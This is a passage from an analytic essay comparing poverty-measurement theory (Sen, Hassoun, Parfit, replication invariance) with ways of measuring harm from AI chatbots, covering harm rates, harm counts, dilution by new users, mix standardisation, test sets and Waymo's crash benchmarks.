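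Sen's index can fall even further. Population E has four poor people with different poverty gaps, and population F adds six people who aren't poor. Sen's index drops 60%, from 0.4464 to 0.1786, because the share of poor people falls from 100% to 40% and nothing else in the formula changes. The Sen-Shorrocks-Thon index also starts at 0.4464 but falls only to 0.2429, because the newcomers' poverty gaps of zero make the gaps more unequal across the population, which offsets part of the fall.

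Migration produces such changes all the time. When a well-off person migrates, most measures show poverty falling in the new country and rising in the old one, even if the move affects no poor person in either. Bossert and colleagues add that measured poverty can fall in the new country even if the migrant's business takes income from a poor person there.

Hassoun thinks these indices are no better as guides to policy than as descriptions of poverty, because they would favour spending money on attracting rich residents over helping the poor. AI developers would face a similar incentive. A developer with 1.2 million harmed users out of 800 million could cut its harm rate from 0.15% to 0.12% by preventing harm to 240,000 of them. It could reach the same rate by signing up 200 million people who come to no harm.

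### Adding up the gaps

Hassoun traces the problem to dividing by the number of people. Her remedy, which others had suggested before, is to stop doing so and just add up the weighted gaps:

x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ + … + xₙᵃ

She calls this the weighted aggregate gap index. With a = 2, it is 1.125 for populations A and C and 1.1875 for B and D, so it rises when a person becomes poor, whether or not anyone else joins. Populations E and F both score about 0.61. The index also keeps part of what Sen wanted, because if a is greater than 1, it rises when money moves from a poor person to someone less poor, as long as both stay below the line.

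Another way to satisfy the axiom is to divide by the number of poor people instead of the whole population. A rich newcomer then has no effect on the average gap among the poor. But this average falls from 0.75 in population A to 0.58 in population B, although the only change is that one more person has become poor. An AI developer that reported the average severity of its incidents would have the same problem, because many additional minor incidents would lower the average. A good measure should therefore also rise when one more person is harmed, as the total does.

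Bossert and colleagues arrive at a similar total by combining their extended focus axiom with several others. They give the example of two countries that each have five million poor people, one with a population of 100 million and the other with ten million. An aid agency can either lift two million people out of poverty in the large country, cutting its poverty rate from 5% to 3%, or lift one million out of poverty in the small one, cutting its rate from 50% to 40%. Someone who wanted the biggest drop in the poverty rate would choose the small country and help half as many people. Bossert and colleagues argue that "a person can feel hunger; a country cannot," so they would choose the large one.

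Paxton objected that such totals are impractical because they can range from zero to infinity. Hassoun replied that real populations are finite. Still, a total is harder to interpret than a percentage. A weighted total of 108,000 means little to a reader who doesn't know how the developer scored each harm.

### Parfit's Two Hells

Parfit argues against judging by averages alone by comparing two imagined cases. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer just as intensely for fifty years minus a day. Average suffering is about one part in 18,000 higher in Hell One, but total suffering is nearly a million times greater in Hell Two. Parfit finds it implausible that a one-day difference could outweigh this.

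Hassoun's total also ranks Hell Two as worse if the gaps stand for each person's suffering. A higher value of a gives more weight to the people who suffer longest, which favours Hell Two, but a would have to be above 250,000 before Hell One came out worse. Parfit also rejects the idea that extra suffering might matter less when there is already a lot of it, because one more person in agony is just as bad however many others are suffering.

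In a third case, Hell Three, most people have lives that are much worse than nothing, and the tyrants who torment them promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. Having the children would raise the average quality of life, so someone who cared only about the average would favour it. A harmful AI product can likewise improve its average by adding users it harms slightly less than its existing ones. Hassoun's axiom doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to newcomers who come to no harm, but measuring total harm does, because every harmed newcomer adds to the total.

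But the Two Hells example does not prove Hassoun's axiom. Everyone in both hells suffers, so the comparison shows that the number of victims matters, but not that the number of unharmed people is irrelevant. A person could consistently believe that Hell Two is worse and that proportions also matter.

### A severity-weighted harm count

Applying Hassoun's total to AI requires an equivalent of the poverty line. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) suggests using a default level of wellbeing. An action harms someone if it causes their wellbeing to fall below that default. The amount of harm is how far their wellbeing falls below the lower of the default and what it would have been otherwise.

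For example, suppose the default is 100 and a chatbot user's wellbeing is 60, but would have been 70 without the chatbot. The user is 40 points below the default, but the chatbot has done only 10 points of harm. If the user would have been at 60 anyway, it has done none. On this definition, people who are already in distress when they join add nothing to the harm count unless the chatbot makes them worse off. This harm is difficult to measure, because nobody can observe how a user would have fared without the chatbot.

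Suppose a developer could estimate the harm to each user on a scale from 0 to 1. It could then square the scores and add them up, just as Hassoun does with poverty gaps. In this invented example, 400 million unharmed newcomers join while 20,000 existing users go from mild harm, scored 0.2, to grave harm, scored 0.8:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 million | 1.2 billion |
| Mildly harmed users | 1.1 million | 1.08 million |
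| Gravely harmed users | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Harm count | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Harm rate | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Severity-weighted harm count | 108,000 | 120,000 |

The harm rate falls by a third, the plain harm count stays the same, and the severity-weighted count rises by 11%. Only the severity-weighted count reflects what happened to the existing users.

The weighting has its own problem, because enough mild harms can add up to one grave harm. With the scores in the table, 16 mildly harmed users count as much as one gravely harmed user. A developer could therefore cause one more grave harm, prevent 17 mild ones and report an improvement. Cubing the scores instead of squaring them would raise that number from 16 to 64, but no exponent removes the problem.

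One response is to hold that no number of mild harms can outweigh a grave one. Parfit discusses a view of this form held by John Henry Newman, that no amount of pain could be as bad as the smallest sin. Parfit considers such views coherent, and more plausible when the two things belong to quite different categories. A death and a bad evening are probably different enough. But there are many degrees of harm between them, and wherever the developer drew the line, some harm just above it would outweigh any number of harms just below it. It may be better to publish a separate count for each level of severity and let readers judge the trade-offs.

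Any total also doesn't show who suffers the harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Under one policy, all the victims come from a single poor minority, and under the other, they are selected at random. The totals are identical, but most people would feel very differently about the two policies.

### When harmed people leave

Hassoun's total also falls when a poor person dies. She accepts that there would be less poverty if poor people died, but denies that this is a reason to kill anyone. Her index describes how much poverty there is, and deciding what to do about it requires other values and good judgement. She also notes that many ordinary indices fall when a poor person dies. If one of the two poor people in population C died, her total would fall by 50% and the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke index by 43%.

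This objection is more pressing for AI, because a company can easily ban harmed users. The company's harm count and harm rate would both fall, just as they do when such users leave for a competitor. The banned users might be no better off, and some might move to a less careful chatbot.

Hassoun's distinction between describing and deciding is correct, but I doubt it is enough here. Once journalists and regulators judge companies by a number, companies will try to improve that number. Hassoun criticises the standard indices for favouring rich newcomers when used as guides to policy. She concedes that her own index, used in the same way, would imply that killing poor people is a way to meet need, which she considers even worse, though some of the other indices also imply this.

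Part of the problem disappears if the developer counts harm over a longer period. Unlike poverty, which is a condition that ends when a person dies, many harms are events that can still be counted after the person leaves. If a chatbot harms a user in March and the company bans that user in April, the user drops out of the weekly figures, but the harm still belongs in the total for the year. Even a yearly total would miss any harm the user later suffered on another product.

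The harm count can also make a company look worse for doing good. Suppose 100 million people switch from a chatbot that harms 0.30% of its users to one that harms 0.15%, and that these rates depend only on the chatbot. The first company's harm count falls by 300,000 and the second company's rises by 150,000. Worldwide, 150,000 fewer people are harmed, but the safer company reports an increase. Bossert and colleagues want to reduce poverty wherever it is, so the worldwide total is what matters to them. A single company's harm count doesn't show whether its new users would have been safer elsewhere.

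## The view that harm should be measured per user

People who favour measuring harm per user think a safety figure should describe how dangerous a product is to use, however many people use it. When people switch to a safer chatbot, its harm count rises but its harm rate stays the same, and the rate is what they would have wanted to know before switching.

### The case for a rate

The main argument for measuring harm per user is the likelihood principle, which requires a measure to indicate how likely one is to meet a poor person, or here a harmed user, in a given population. The International Poverty Centre's *Headcount Poverty Comparisons* (2005), a one-page note by Subramanian, calls this a strong argument for rates. In its example, 30 out of 100 people are poor at first, and 40 out of 200 are poor later. The number of poor people rises by a third, but the chance that a randomly chosen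 person is poor falls from 30% to 20%.

A harm count doesn't show how likely each user is to be harmed. Suppose a small chatbot harms 100 of its 10,000 users and a large one harms 1.2 million of its 800 million. The large chatbot's harm count is 12,000 times higher, but it harms only 0.15% of its users, while the small one harms 1%. Using the small one is therefore nearly seven times as risky. If a regulator ranked products by harm count, the ranking would mostly reflect how many users each product has.

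Counting harms also penalises developers for gaining users. Suppose a developer cuts the harm rate by a third for every group of users, and the average falls from 0.15% to 0.10%. Over the same period, the number of users doubles from 800 million to 1.6 billion. The product is safer for everyone, yet the harm count rises from 1.2 million to 1.6 million. ChatGPT grew so much between March 2025 and September 2026 that any harm rate for it would have had to fall by 58% to keep the count level.

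The same difficulty arises in measuring poverty. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, reports that populations are growing by nearly 2.5% a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, and by 0.5% a year elsewhere. The number of extremely poor people in the world may therefore rise even if the poverty rate falls within these countries. It would be odd to say that a government had failed if it made its citizens less likely to be poor but population growth increased the number of poor people.

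The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging societies from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who one would be in them. Hassoun rejects the likelihood principle but accepts that someone behind the veil might reasonably choose the society with the smaller proportion of poor people. Likewise, a person who is equally likely to become any of a chatbot's users should prefer a harm rate of 0.13% to one of 0.15%, and has no reason to care how many other users there are. Hassoun takes the veil argument as a reason to think that proportions matter, but not that they measure the amount of poverty.

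### Merging two identical societies

Economists also have a more technical reason for using rates. Replication invariance requires a measure to stay the same when a population is copied any number of times. If M(X) is the measured poverty of population X, then

M(X, X, …, X) = M(X)

Chakravarty and colleagues explain the idea with a merger of two identical societies, each with 100 people of whom 30 are poor. The combined society has 200 people of whom 60 are poor, and its poverty rate is still 30%. Nobody's life has changed, so it seems natural that measured poverty shouldn't change either.

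The axiom is also very convenient. Economists wrote most of their requirements for populations of a fixed size, and replication extends them to populations of different sizes. To compare a society of three people with a society of four, one can make four copies of the first and three of the second, so that both have twelve people, and then apply the usual rules. The Lorenz curve, a standard graph of how much of a society's income goes to its poorest 10%, 20% and so on, relies on the same idea, because it shows only shares, whatever the size of the population.

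*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank textbook, lists the axiom, which it calls population invariance, among six "basic properties" of a poverty measure. *On Some Problems of Variable Population Poverty Comparisons* describes it as "generally considered to be an innocuous requirement", and Chakravarty and colleagues write that economists adopt such axioms "without much thought". Hassoun suspects that proportions may seem relevant to economists partly because they want to keep using tools like the Lorenz curve.

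The merger makes the axiom look more obvious than it is. Both societies already existed, each with 30 poor people, so there were 60 poor people before and after the merger. Someone who counts poor people can therefore agree that nothing has changed. Since the merger fits both the rate view and the count view, it gives no reason to choose between them.

Suppose a society has 100 people, 30 of them poor, and 100 more people come into existence, 30 of them also poor. The poverty rate is still 30%, but twice as many people are living in poverty. *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality* sets out a rival to the replication invariance axiom, called replication scaling. Under this axiom, two copies of a population contain twice as much poverty as one, and three copies contain three times as much. Similarly, an AI product might launch in a second country with as many users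 as the first and harm them just as often. Replication invariance requires measured harm to stay the same, even though the launch has doubled the number of victims.

The problem is clearest when everyone is already poor, because the poverty rate is then 100% and can't rise however many more poor people join. Similarly, an app that harmed all of its 1,000 users would have the same harm rate if it grew to a million users and harmed all of them.

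The case for rates depends mainly on the likelihood principle, which makes the number of unharmed people relevant. Replication invariance doesn't by itself imply that unharmed newcomers should lower measured harm. For example, the average poverty gap among the poor stays the same when a population is copied, and also when rich people are added.

### When the rate falls and the count rises

Rates and counts often move in opposite directions. Chakravarty and colleagues cite World Bank figures showing that the number of people living on less than two dollars a day rose from 2.5 billion in 1987 to 2.8 billion in 1998, while their share of the population fell from 61.0% to 56.1%. These figures imply total populations of 4.1 and 5.0 billion, almost a billion below the world's population in each year, so the shares probably cover only developing countries.

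The regional figures also depend on the measure. In South Asia, the number of poor people rose by more than 180 million, while the poverty rate fell by 2.7 percentage points. In sub-Saharan Africa, the number rose by 38% and the rate by only 2%, so a reader who saw only the rate would have thought little had changed there.

In Ghana, the choice of poverty measure became part of a political argument. Between 1987 and 1991, the poverty rate fell by about one percentage point a year while the population grew by about 2% a year. Chakravarty and colleagues recount that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund presented the falling rate as a success for the economic reforms they had recommended. Critics of the reforms saw more poor people in the streets.

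The economist Ravi Kanbur examined this dispute in a 2001 policy brief for IFPRI, a food policy research institute. Kanbur calls the two camps "Finance Ministry" and "Civil Society", and reports that very few people believed the Finance Ministry camp when it announced that poverty had fallen. Its analysts concluded that the public didn't understand the statistics or that their critics represented special interests. Kanbur offers three better explanations. First, the poverty figures didn't properly reflect the decline of public services. Second, poverty had fallen in the countryside but risen in the cities, so an organisation working with street children in Accra, the capital, had good reason to think things were getting worse. Third, the critics were thinking of the number of poor people, which Kanbur says grew substantially.

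That last explanation is weaker than it looks. If the poverty rate drops by one percentage point and the population grows by 2%, the number of poor people rises only if more than about 51% of people were already poor. Even at a starting rate of 60%, the number would rise by only 0.3% a year. Either Ghana's exact figures were less favourable than these round ones, or the other two explanations account for most of the disbelief.

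More recent figures show the same divergence. According to a World Bank report quoted by Ashenews Daily, extreme poverty in sub-Saharan Africa became less common between 1990 and 2024, while the number of people in it rose from 282 million to 464 million. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) gives both measures together: 811 million people, or one in ten, live on less than three dollars a day.

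A choice between the two can also change what a promise requires. In 1996, governments meeting in Rome pledged to halve the number of undernourished people by 2015. In 2000, the United Nations' Millennium Declaration promised to halve the proportion of people in hunger and extreme poverty. The UN later restated the target as a share of developing countries' population and moved the starting date back to 1990. The philosopher Pogge, in *Millions Killed by Clever Dilution of Our Promise*, worked out what each version would require if it applied to extreme poverty:

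| Promise | What had to halve by 2015 | Cut in the number of poor people | Poor people allowed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1996 | Their number since 1996 | 50% | 828 million |
| Millennium Declaration, 2000 | Their share of the world's people since 2000 | 40% | 993 million |
| Restated goal | Their share of developing countries' people since 1990 | 27% | 1,324 million |

The last version allows nearly 500 million more poor people than the first, though the goal in all three is to "halve" poverty. The earlier starting date also let governments count progress they had already made. East Asia and the Pacific, for example, had met the target by 1999, a year before it was adopted.

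Pogge objects that governments weakened the target while making it sound the same, not that they used a rate. The world's population was expected to grow by 20% between 2000 and 2015, so halving the number of poor people was equivalent to cutting the poverty rate by 58%, and governments could have promised that cut instead. A defender of rates can accept this objection and ask AI developers to state what their own targets would mean for the number of harmed users.

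### Whose risk falls

An AI system has 800 million users, of whom 1.2 million come to harm. If 400 million new users join and none of them are harmed, a randomly chosen user's risk falls from 0.15% to 0.10% because the newcomers are now counted, but every existing user faces the same risk as before.

The answer lies in the reference class, the group of people from which a probability is calculated. Before the newcomers arrive, "a random user" means one of 800 million people. Afterwards it means one of 1.2 billion. The new probability is

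(2/3 × 0.15%) + (1/3 × 0%) = 0.10%

Neither of the risks in this formula has changed since the newcomers arrived. All that has changed is who might be chosen.

A woman who has used the chatbot for two years belongs to both the existing users and the users as a whole. Because she knows when she joined, the narrower group is the better guide to her own risk. Her risk is still 0.15%, while a newcomer's is zero. The published rate of 0.10% is correct for someone who picks a user without knowing when that person joined, such as a journalist drawing names from the full list, but it doesn't describe the risk for existing users or newcomers.

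The likelihood principle has this limitation because it concerns an observer's chance of meeting a poor person. When rich people move to a city, a visitor becomes less likely to meet a poor person, but residents who were already poor are still poor.

Defenders of rates can fairly reply that every probability needs a reference class, and that 0.15% is an average too. Some existing users are teenagers in crisis and others only ask for recipes. Splitting them into ever smaller groups would eventually leave groups of one, where the rate is either 0% or 100% and useless for prediction. No rate is therefore the only correct measure of a product's risk. But a comparison over time needs the same group at the start and the end, and "all current users" is a different set of people each time.

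The argument from the veil of ignorance also depends on the reference class. In it, a person chooses which of two societies to enter, knowing they will be a member of the one they pick. This fits a choice between two chatbots. To compare one chatbot before and after it grows, it may be better to imagine being any of the 1.2 billion people who eventually use it. Before the growth, 400 million of them aren't users, so they can't be harmed by using it. The risk behind the veil is then 1.2 million people harmed out of 1.2 billion, or 0.10%, both before and after.

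If some of the newcomers are also harmed, the two measures can change in opposite directions. Suppose 0.05% of them, or 200,000 people, are harmed. The rate per user falls from 0.15% to about 0.12%. The risk to someone who might be any of the 1.2 billion people rises from 0.10% to about 0.12%, because 400 million of them now face a danger they didn't face before. This assumes that the newcomers would otherwise have been safe, which may be wrong if they came from a rival chatbot.

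### Whether additions are ever mere

All this assumes that new users don't change the risk to existing users, and a defender of rates might doubt that this is ever true. Subscriptions from new users can pay for safety research, and a larger user base makes rare problems easier to find. A fault that appears once in 100 million conversations would occur about once a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations, but only about once every three years in one with 100,000. If growth makes a product safer in these ways, perhaps a measure of its safety should improve as it grows.

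Growth could also make a product more dangerous. If a company has enough staff to review 10,000 flagged conversations a day and newcomers raise the number flagged from 10,000 to 15,000, a third will go unread, including some from existing users. Newcomers may also change the model itself. If a developer trains its chatbot on users' ratings and most newcomers prefer cheerful, agreeable answers, the chatbot may become more agreeable towards people with delusions too.

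Hassoun's axiom allows for such effects, since measured poverty may fall if the newcomers' money reaches the poor. Similarly, if growth pays for better safeguards, fewer existing users will be harmed, and a measure should reflect that improvement. The table applies this to 800 million existing users with a starting harm rate of 0.15%, joined by 400 million newcomers, none of whom are harmed.

| Effect of growth on existing users | Their new rate | Harm count | Rate for all users |
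|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for better safeguards | 0.12% | 960,000 | 0.08% |
| None (mere addition) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.10% |
| Overloads the reviewers | 0.18% | 1.44 million | 0.12% |

The rate for all users falls from 0.15% in every row. In the first row, judging the developer by this rate would give it credit for both the safeguards and the new users. In the last row, the rate falls by a fifth even though growth has harmed 240,000 more existing users. The effects of growth are therefore a reason to look at existing users directly, but they don't justify a measure that improves whenever the product grows.

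It also doesn't matter much if pure mere addition never happens. Economists accept that poverty rises if one poor person loses income and nothing else changes, although in reality that person would also spend less in other people's shops. Such axioms, including Hassoun's no-mere-addition axiom, isolate one change to test how a measure responds to it.

A subtler version of the objection is that new users can be a sign that the system has improved. Hassoun considers the suggestion that poverty should depend on proportions when a country's good conditions allow it to support more rich people. The AI equivalent would be parents who let their children use a chatbot because it has become safer. Hassoun replies that a population can be better in some way without containing less poverty. If the chatbot has become safer, existing users should also be harmed less often. Their harm rate would be much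 better evidence of this than the number of people signing up, since people also join because a product is cheap, fashionable or built into their phones.

The published figures for ChatGPT don't show whether growth helps or hurts existing users. Its undesired responses became rarer while it was growing, but OpenAI had also updated the model, and might have made that update without the extra users. A better test would compare long-standing users in countries where a chatbot grew quickly with those in countries where it grew slowly, before and after the growth.

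### Where a rate is useful

A school choosing between two chatbots wants to know how likely each one is to harm a pupil, and the total number of people harmed worldwide would help very little. Ideally the school would have a harm rate for children, but even a rate for all users is more useful than a total, as long as the two products have similar users and their developers define harm in the same way.

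The number of users still affects a per-user harm rate, because chance moves the rate more when there are fewer users. If a product with 10,000 users harms 0.15% of people on average, the expected number harmed is 15, but chance alone could make it 7 or 23. Its published rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.23% without any difference in safety. For a product with 800 million users, chance would hardly affect the rate. In a ranking of many products by harm rate, small ones would tend to fill both the top and the bottom.

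A country's poverty rate is some evidence of how easily it could relieve its own poverty, and a harm rate is similarly some evidence of what a developer can afford. A developer with many paying users for each user harmed can probably do more for those it harms, so a low harm rate could be a reason to expect more of it.

What a rate usually can't show is whether existing users have become safer, because dilution can produce the same fall.

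The exception is a fall in the harm rate that is too large for newcomers to explain. If 400 million people join 800 million and nobody leaves, even unharmed newcomers can't bring a rate of 0.15% below 0.10%. If the rate fell to 0.09%, at most 1.08 million existing users could have been harmed, or 0.135% of them. A reader could then conclude that existing users had become safer on average without knowing anything about the newcomers.

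## The view that trends should be measured on a fixed mix of users

Most falls in a harm rate are small enough that the arrival of new users could have caused them. Some people would therefore keep the rate but require any claim of improvement to be based on a fixed mix of users. On this view, if workplace users made up 10% of a chatbot's users last year and 30% this year, the developer should calculate how the rate would have changed if the mix had stayed the same, and report that change.

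Researchers who study self-driving cars already follow this rule. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a case in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* where a system drives better than before but now operates in areas with more crashes. They recommend a baseline that reflects the larger area, so that the comparison isolates driving quality.

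An AI developer can make such comparisons in four main ways. It can follow the same users over time, recalculate the average with fixed group shares, count only the people or conversations at risk, or run a fixed set of tests.

### Following the same users

The simplest method is to compare harm rates between the two periods only for people who used the chatbot in both. This prevents newcomers from diluting the rate and departures from distorting it. In the earlier example, the average dropped from 0.15% to about 0.11% when 10 million high-risk users left. The users who stayed had a rate of about 0.11% in both periods, so this method correctly shows no change.

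The method fails if people leave because of the harm. If a chatbot gets worse but everyone it newly harms quits before the second measurement, the harm rate among those who stay doesn't change. A developer can reduce this problem by counting all harm during the period to anyone who was a user at the start, including those who later left, although it can't see what happens to them afterwards.

People also change the longer they use a product. Someone who starts using a chatbot in a crisis may recover within weeks whatever it tells them, so the rate of distress among a year's newcomers could fall while the product stays the same. An unhealthy attachment to a chatbot might instead take months to develop. Comparing people at the same stage would be fairer. For example, a developer could compare the third month of use for people who joined in January 2025 with the third month for those who joined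 in January 2026. But the two groups are different people, so the developer would again have to adjust for the mix.

### Recalculating the average with fixed shares

Demographers have long had to compare death rates between countries with young and old populations. Their usual solution is direct standardisation, which multiplies each group's current rate by a fixed share and adds up the results:

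standardised rate = sum of (fixed share × current rate) over all groups

Suppose a chatbot has private and workplace users, and the workplace group grows:

| Group | Share before | Share after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 90% | 70% | 0.15% | 0.14% |
| Workplace | 10% | 30% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.140% | 0.113% |

The ordinary average falls by 19%. With the old shares, the new rate would be 0.9 × 0.14% + 0.1 × 0.05% = 0.131%, a fall of only 6%. With the new shares in both periods, the rate falls from 0.120% to 0.113%, also about 6%.

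The choice of shares can matter much more than this, because a fixed mix becomes outdated. Suppose instead that the workplace rate rises from 0.05% to 0.09% and workplace users now make up 60% of the total. The standardised rate falls from 0.140% to 0.135% on the old mix, but rises from 0.090% to 0.110% on the current one. The old mix gives workplace users a weight of only 10%, even though their rate is rising and they are now the majority. For ChatGPT, a mix from October 2025 would already be out of date, because at least a third of its current users have arrived since then.

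Statisticians who measure inflation have the same trouble with a fixed basket of goods, so they update the basket regularly and link the comparisons. A developer could likewise compare each year with the next on a mix of users that suits both years.

Standardisation also adjusts only for the groups that the developer distinguishes. OpenAI could hold the share of each age group and country fixed, but the standardised rate would still fall through dilution if newcomers of every age and country were in distress less often than existing users.

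### Kitagawa's decomposition

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the change in an average into a part that comes from rates and a part that comes from shares. For each group, take the midpoint between its old and new share, and the midpoint between its old and new rate. Then

rate effect = sum of (midpoint share × change in rate)

mix effect = sum of (midpoint rate × change in share)

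In the table, the private group's midpoint share is 80% and its rate falls by 0.01 points. The workplace rate doesn't change, so the rate effect is 0.8 × −0.01, or −0.008 points.

The private group's midpoint rate is 0.145% and its share falls by 20 percentage points, which contributes −0.029 points to the mix effect. The workplace group's midpoint rate is 0.05% and its share rises by 20 points, which contributes +0.010. The mix effect is therefore −0.019 points. The two effects together account for the full fall of 0.027 points, from 0.140% to 0.113%. About 70% of the apparent improvement comes from the change in who is using the chatbot.

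The midpoints avoid an arbitrary choice between the old and new values. The rate effect would be −0.009 with the old shares and −0.007 with the new shares, and Kitagawa's answer is halfway between them. Using the old shares for the rate effect and the old rates for the mix effect would give −0.009 and −0.020, which together overshoot the true change by 0.002 because the private group shrank and improved at the same time.

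A rate effect can appear even if the developer didn't improve its model. Private users might have become safer because their lives got better, or because the riskiest of them left. The decomposition only rules out changes in the shares of the groups in the table as the cause.

### Newcomers with no earlier rate

Kitagawa's method needs a rate for every group in both periods. A new group has no earlier rate, and inventing one can produce almost any answer.

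Suppose existing users' rate falls from 0.15% to 0.14%, while newcomers with a rate of 0.05% come to make up 20% of all users. The average falls by 0.028 percentage points, to 0.122%. To split this fall into a rate effect and a mix effect with Kitagawa's formula, the developer has to guess the newcomers' earlier rate, because they weren't yet using its product. If it guesses 0.05%, the rate effect is −0.009 points and the mix effect is −0.019. If it guesses 0.15%, the two values swap, which roughly doubles the progress the developer can claim.

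A better split uses only rates that exist. If P and P′ are the existing users' old and new rates, Q is the newcomers' rate and s is their share of all users, the new average is P′ + s(Q − P′). Subtracting the old average, P, gives

change in average = (P′ − P) + s(Q − P′)

The first bracket is how much the average would have changed if nobody had joined, which is −0.010 points here. The rest is dilution by the new users, 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.14), or −0.018 points, which is nearly two-thirds of the fall.

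If some users have left, the developer should calculate P and P′ only from those who stayed, and report the effect of departures separately. That effect is the earlier rate among those who stayed minus the old average. In the example where 10 million users leave, it is about −0.036 points.

### Counting only people or conversations at risk

An at-risk denominator includes only the people or conversations in which the harm could occur. OpenAI uses one when it reports reductions in undesired responses, so new users who never have a sensitive conversation can't lower the rate.

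The rate then depends on which conversations the developer flags as sensitive. Suppose it flags a million, and the chatbot responds badly in 100,000 of them, or 10%. The developer then changes its detection system to flag a million more conversations that are milder, of which 20,000 contain a bad response. The rate drops to 6%, although the chatbot's answers haven't changed.

This could easily happen by accident. OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations. Many false positives are probably easy to answer well, such as a pupil's question about suicide in *Hamlet*. Looser flagging would therefore lower the rate of bad responses and raise the share of users who appear to be in distress. If a developer's two figures move in opposite directions like this, a change in its detection system may be the reason.

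An at-risk rate also doesn't count the harm of putting more people at risk. If a chatbot makes its users more emotionally reliant on it, there will be more sensitive conversations, but the chatbot may handle each one as well as before.

### Fixed test sets

A developer can also give its old and new models the same test conversations, so that neither newcomers nor departures affect the scores.

OpenAI chooses hard conversations for its tests so that scores have room to improve, and warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A score of 92% on the psychosis test, for instance, doesn't mean that ChatGPT responds badly in 8% of real conversations about psychosis.

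Choosing hard cases can also exaggerate progress, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. Suppose an old model has a 10% chance of failing in any of 10,000 conversations, and the developer keeps the 1,000 in which it failed. The old model's score on this set is zero, but it would score about 90% if the developer ran it again. To avoid mistaking this difference for progress, the developer should run both models afresh on the chosen conversations.

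Tests also become outdated. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 170 cover only known risks, mostly with predetermined prompts. A new kind of harm wouldn't affect scores on those tests. Yu and colleagues also warn that models may have seen supposedly unseen test questions during training, which can raise their scores without making them safer.

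### Weighting test failures by real-world use

Test scores give no indication of how often each problem comes up in practice. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the share of real messages that fall into it:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from a safety test called AIR 2024, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Here are the results per million messages:

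| Category | Requests refused in the test | Such requests per million messages | Requests not refused per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 9,000 |

The last column shows the formula's results for the published inputs. Yu and colleagues report about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which would be correct only if the two categories' prevalences were swapped.

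In the test, the model is seven times as likely to fail on sexual content as on self-harm. Requests for sexual content are also much more common, so after weighting, a given message is about 800 times as likely to lead to a failure on sexual content as to one on self-harm. The formula leaves out severity, so sexual content isn't necessarily the bigger danger. One harmful answer about self-harm could matter more than thousands of explicit stories. Yu and colleagues separately recommend grading harms by severity.

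The weighting can also reintroduce dilution, because extra harmless messages lower every prevalence, and therefore every calibrated frequency, even though the model refuses as often as before. The developer should use current prevalences to estimate how often failures happen now, but should apply the same prevalences to the old and new models when measuring a trend.

### How Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive

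Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes an unusually detailed comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes that inflated an airbag and 82% fewer with any reported injury.

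"The same areas" takes some work, because robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which is often the busiest part of a city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe Waymo's solution. They divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculate the human crash rate in each one. They then weight the cells by Waymo's mileage:

adjusted human rate = sum of (Waymo's miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / Waymo's total miles

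Direct standardisation, with Waymo's own driving as the fixed mix, estimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo does. In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The increase was 21% in Los Angeles and 14% in Phoenix.

In San Francisco, the adjustment changed direction as the service grew. Waymo's first 100,000 miles there were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, so the adjusted human rate was below the city's average. The company then expanded into the busier north-east. In the Phoenix area, its older cars drove only in the suburb of Chandler, where the adjustment made almost no difference. Growth therefore took Waymo onto more dangerous streets, the reverse of dilution, so its crash rate could have risen without its cars driving any worse.

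Waymo's own researchers designed the adjustment, and it favours the company. According to Waymo's release notes (Waymo, 2025), the human benchmarks rose by 18% to 29%, depending on the type of crash, when the company adopted it in October 2024. But even if the adjustment still raises the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, removing it would only lower the reduction in those crashes from 82% to about 77%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a US road safety institute, offers some independent support. It reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

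The main figures don't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data Waymo uses are annual averages. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, added hourly traffic data and found that people driving at the same places and times as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. People do only about 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., when crash rates are highest. Waymo's share is about four times as large, according to Awan's *Waymo research* (2026). With adjustments for both place and time, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles.

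### What changes when Waymo adds cities or motorways

These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury, up to June 2026:

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
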